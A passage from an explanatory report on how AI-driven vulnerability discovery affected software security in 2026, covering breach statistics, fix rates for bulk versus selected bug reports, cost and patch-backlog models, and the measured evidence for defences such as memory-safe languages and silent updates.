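Attackers may also have had little reason to change methods. Pesoli and colleagues argue that they choose the cheapest reliable way in, which is often a stolen password or a deceptive email. Cheaper exploits would not help a criminal who can already buy an employee's password. In Verizon's 2025 figures, attackers got in through exploited flaws in 20% of breaches and through stolen logins in 22%. Mandiant, which investigates a different mix of cases, put exploited flaws at 33%.

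Attack times for flaws disclosed after September would be a useful test, because by then anyone could download GLM-5.3. If those times also stay flat, lack of access would be a poor explanation. Decoys could also help show whether attackers are trying much harder but defenders are holding them off, or whether attackers haven't adopted the tools. In the first case, attempts on decoys should rise while break-ins at real organisations stay level. In the second, both should stay level. Investigators would also need to record when AI played a part in an intrusion, which they rarely do.

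Garrity traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Of these, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks, which is close to the rate for all flaws, so AI-found flaws do not yet appear especially useful to attackers. Many of the 1,061 were recent, so the figure may rise. Garrity concludes that the effect so far is "real but modest".

### Who repairs what agents find

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Lbath and colleagues collected, for nine programmes, the share of reports that led to fixes. The programmes include FuzzingBrain, an AI system for finding flaws; Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits runs for open-source projects; and syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel that predates language models.

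| Programme | How reports reach the maintainers | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Through the project's own testing | 23,907 | 71% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
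| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Maintainers fixed 58 to 94% of selected reports but only 5 to 26% of those sent in bulk. Selection may not explain the gap, because the programmes also differed in the seriousness of the flaws, the quality of the reports and how long maintainers had to fix them. The figures for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot cover fixes within 90 days, while many of Anthropic's reports were less than 90 days old. But bulk reports were going unfixed well before AI agents started sending them, as syzbot's 26% shows.

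Pesoli and colleagues explain the problem with a simple cost model:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T$$

The terms are the amounts of work needed to generate candidate flaws, validate them, assess their impact, prepare a fix, and get the maintainers to review and release it. AI has made the first term much smaller. The others still depend heavily on people, often volunteers working in their evenings.

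Anthropic's two-week search of Firefox illustrates why better models alone won't clear the backlog. The search produced 112 reports, which led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities. If the model cost between $5,000 and $20,000 to run, that is $227 to $909 per vulnerability. If an expert needed half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking added $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. A free model would then cut the combined cost by 47% using the low figures throughout, or by 26% using the high ones. The running and checking costs are both assumptions, and a sanitizer can make checking much cheaper.

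AI can also help repair flaws. Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. OpenAI reports that its partners had to undo only 0.53% of the fixes from its automated repair system, the Defense Factory, though that figure excludes faulty fixes that nobody noticed. Maintainers still have to review and release most such fixes, so these systems reduce the work of preparing a fix more than they reduce the last term in the model.

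### Whether the flaws will run out

Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. That would follow most easily if exploitable flaws are sparse, a term they take from Bruce Schneier, because each fix would then remove a noticeable share of the flaws attackers could find. If flaws are plentiful, attackers can use another one.

One earlier study of mature software found no clear sign that flaws were running out, but another found that they became rarer in OpenBSD after years of audits. The 2026 records show no sign so far that flaws are running out, but they would probably look the same early in a successful clean-up.

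Overlap between searches offers a better test. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the total number within their reach is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

In the CyberGym study's open search, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. That overlap suggests a total of about 39 flaws, of which the two models together found 25. The estimate is rough and probably too low, since both models would tend to find the easy ones. It also covers only flaws that models of that generation could find. Mozilla fixed far more flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview than Opus 4.6 had found there. Even if any one model can find only a few flaws, better models may keep finding more.

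The argument that defenders will eventually win therefore depends on who gets each new model first. If defenders can use it to find flaws and install the fixes before attackers have anything similar, each generation of models leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit. The PHP collision shows the danger if defenders are too slow. When several people are likely to find the same flaw, fixing it stops many attackers from using it, but leaving it unfixed is also riskier.

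Alex Gaynor, a security engineer who works for Anthropic, thinks that fixing flaws one at a time is the wrong approach. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor describes an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database command was open to SQL injection. The team wrote one safe function, moved every command to it and had an automatic check reject any other method, rather than reviewing each command. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and stopped them from coming back. By Gaynor's count, similar changes could address six of the ten most common causes of exploited flaws in 2025. If so, defenders could make progress even if individual flaws are plentiful. But a team already overwhelmed by reports has to leave some waiting while it rebuilds.

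### Who gains

The clearest beneficiaries in 2026 were companies that own their code, can search it with agents and can update their users automatically. They issued most of the additional vulnerability records, and Chrome's figures show that they can fix flaws quickly. Organisations that wait for others to supply fixes benefited much less, and some were probably worse off.

If fixes for a clinic's software appear at a rate of $\lambda$ a month and the clinic takes $W$ months to install each one, the average number of known but open flaws is

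$$L = \lambda W$$

A clinic that takes two months to install updates, and whose software gets one security fix a month, has on average two known flaws unpatched. If fixes become 2.3 times as frequent, in line with the CVE records, it has 4.6. Attackers then have more than twice as many known flaws to choose from, even though the clinic installs updates as quickly as before and the developers may have found every flaw first.

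In a case from February, an AI research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more followed within the week. The attackers didn't need to find a zero-day themselves because a defender's agent had already found the flaw. Keeping it secret wouldn't have been safe either, since somebody else might have found it.

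### Defences with measured effects

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by the evidence that they work, and only memory-safe programming languages received a strong grade. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, as Google wrote more of the system in these languages. If the number of other flaws stayed constant, the number of memory errors fell by more than 90%. But most of this benefit comes from new code, and nobody has shown how to convert very large old programs.

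Several older practices have moderate support:

| Defence | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Separating websites inside Chrome | Reports of flaws that let one site reach another's data fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
| Removing features a system doesn't need | Cut the part of the Linux kernel open to attack by 50 to 85% |
| Installing updates silently | Patched half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 for manual updates |
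| Updating software components automatically | Projects accepted 65% of the security updates, and 3% broke the program |

For the clinics, silent updates are probably the most useful of these. At the measured rates, they would shorten the wait by about a third and so cut the average number of open flaws by the same share, which is not enough to offset a 2.3-fold rise in fixes. The clinics would also need software with fewer flaws, or a network that keeps a hacked booking server away from patient records.

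The evidence for newer, AI-based defences is mostly weak. One vendor reports that 80% of its AI system's intrusion alerts were correct over 120 days. In one scenario of a separate test, AI agents sorting alerts missed at least 40.4% of those from real attacks. Nobody has measured whether restricting access to powerful models reduces misuse. None of the studies behind the grades, even those for the well-supported defences, tested a defence against an attacker using a language model.
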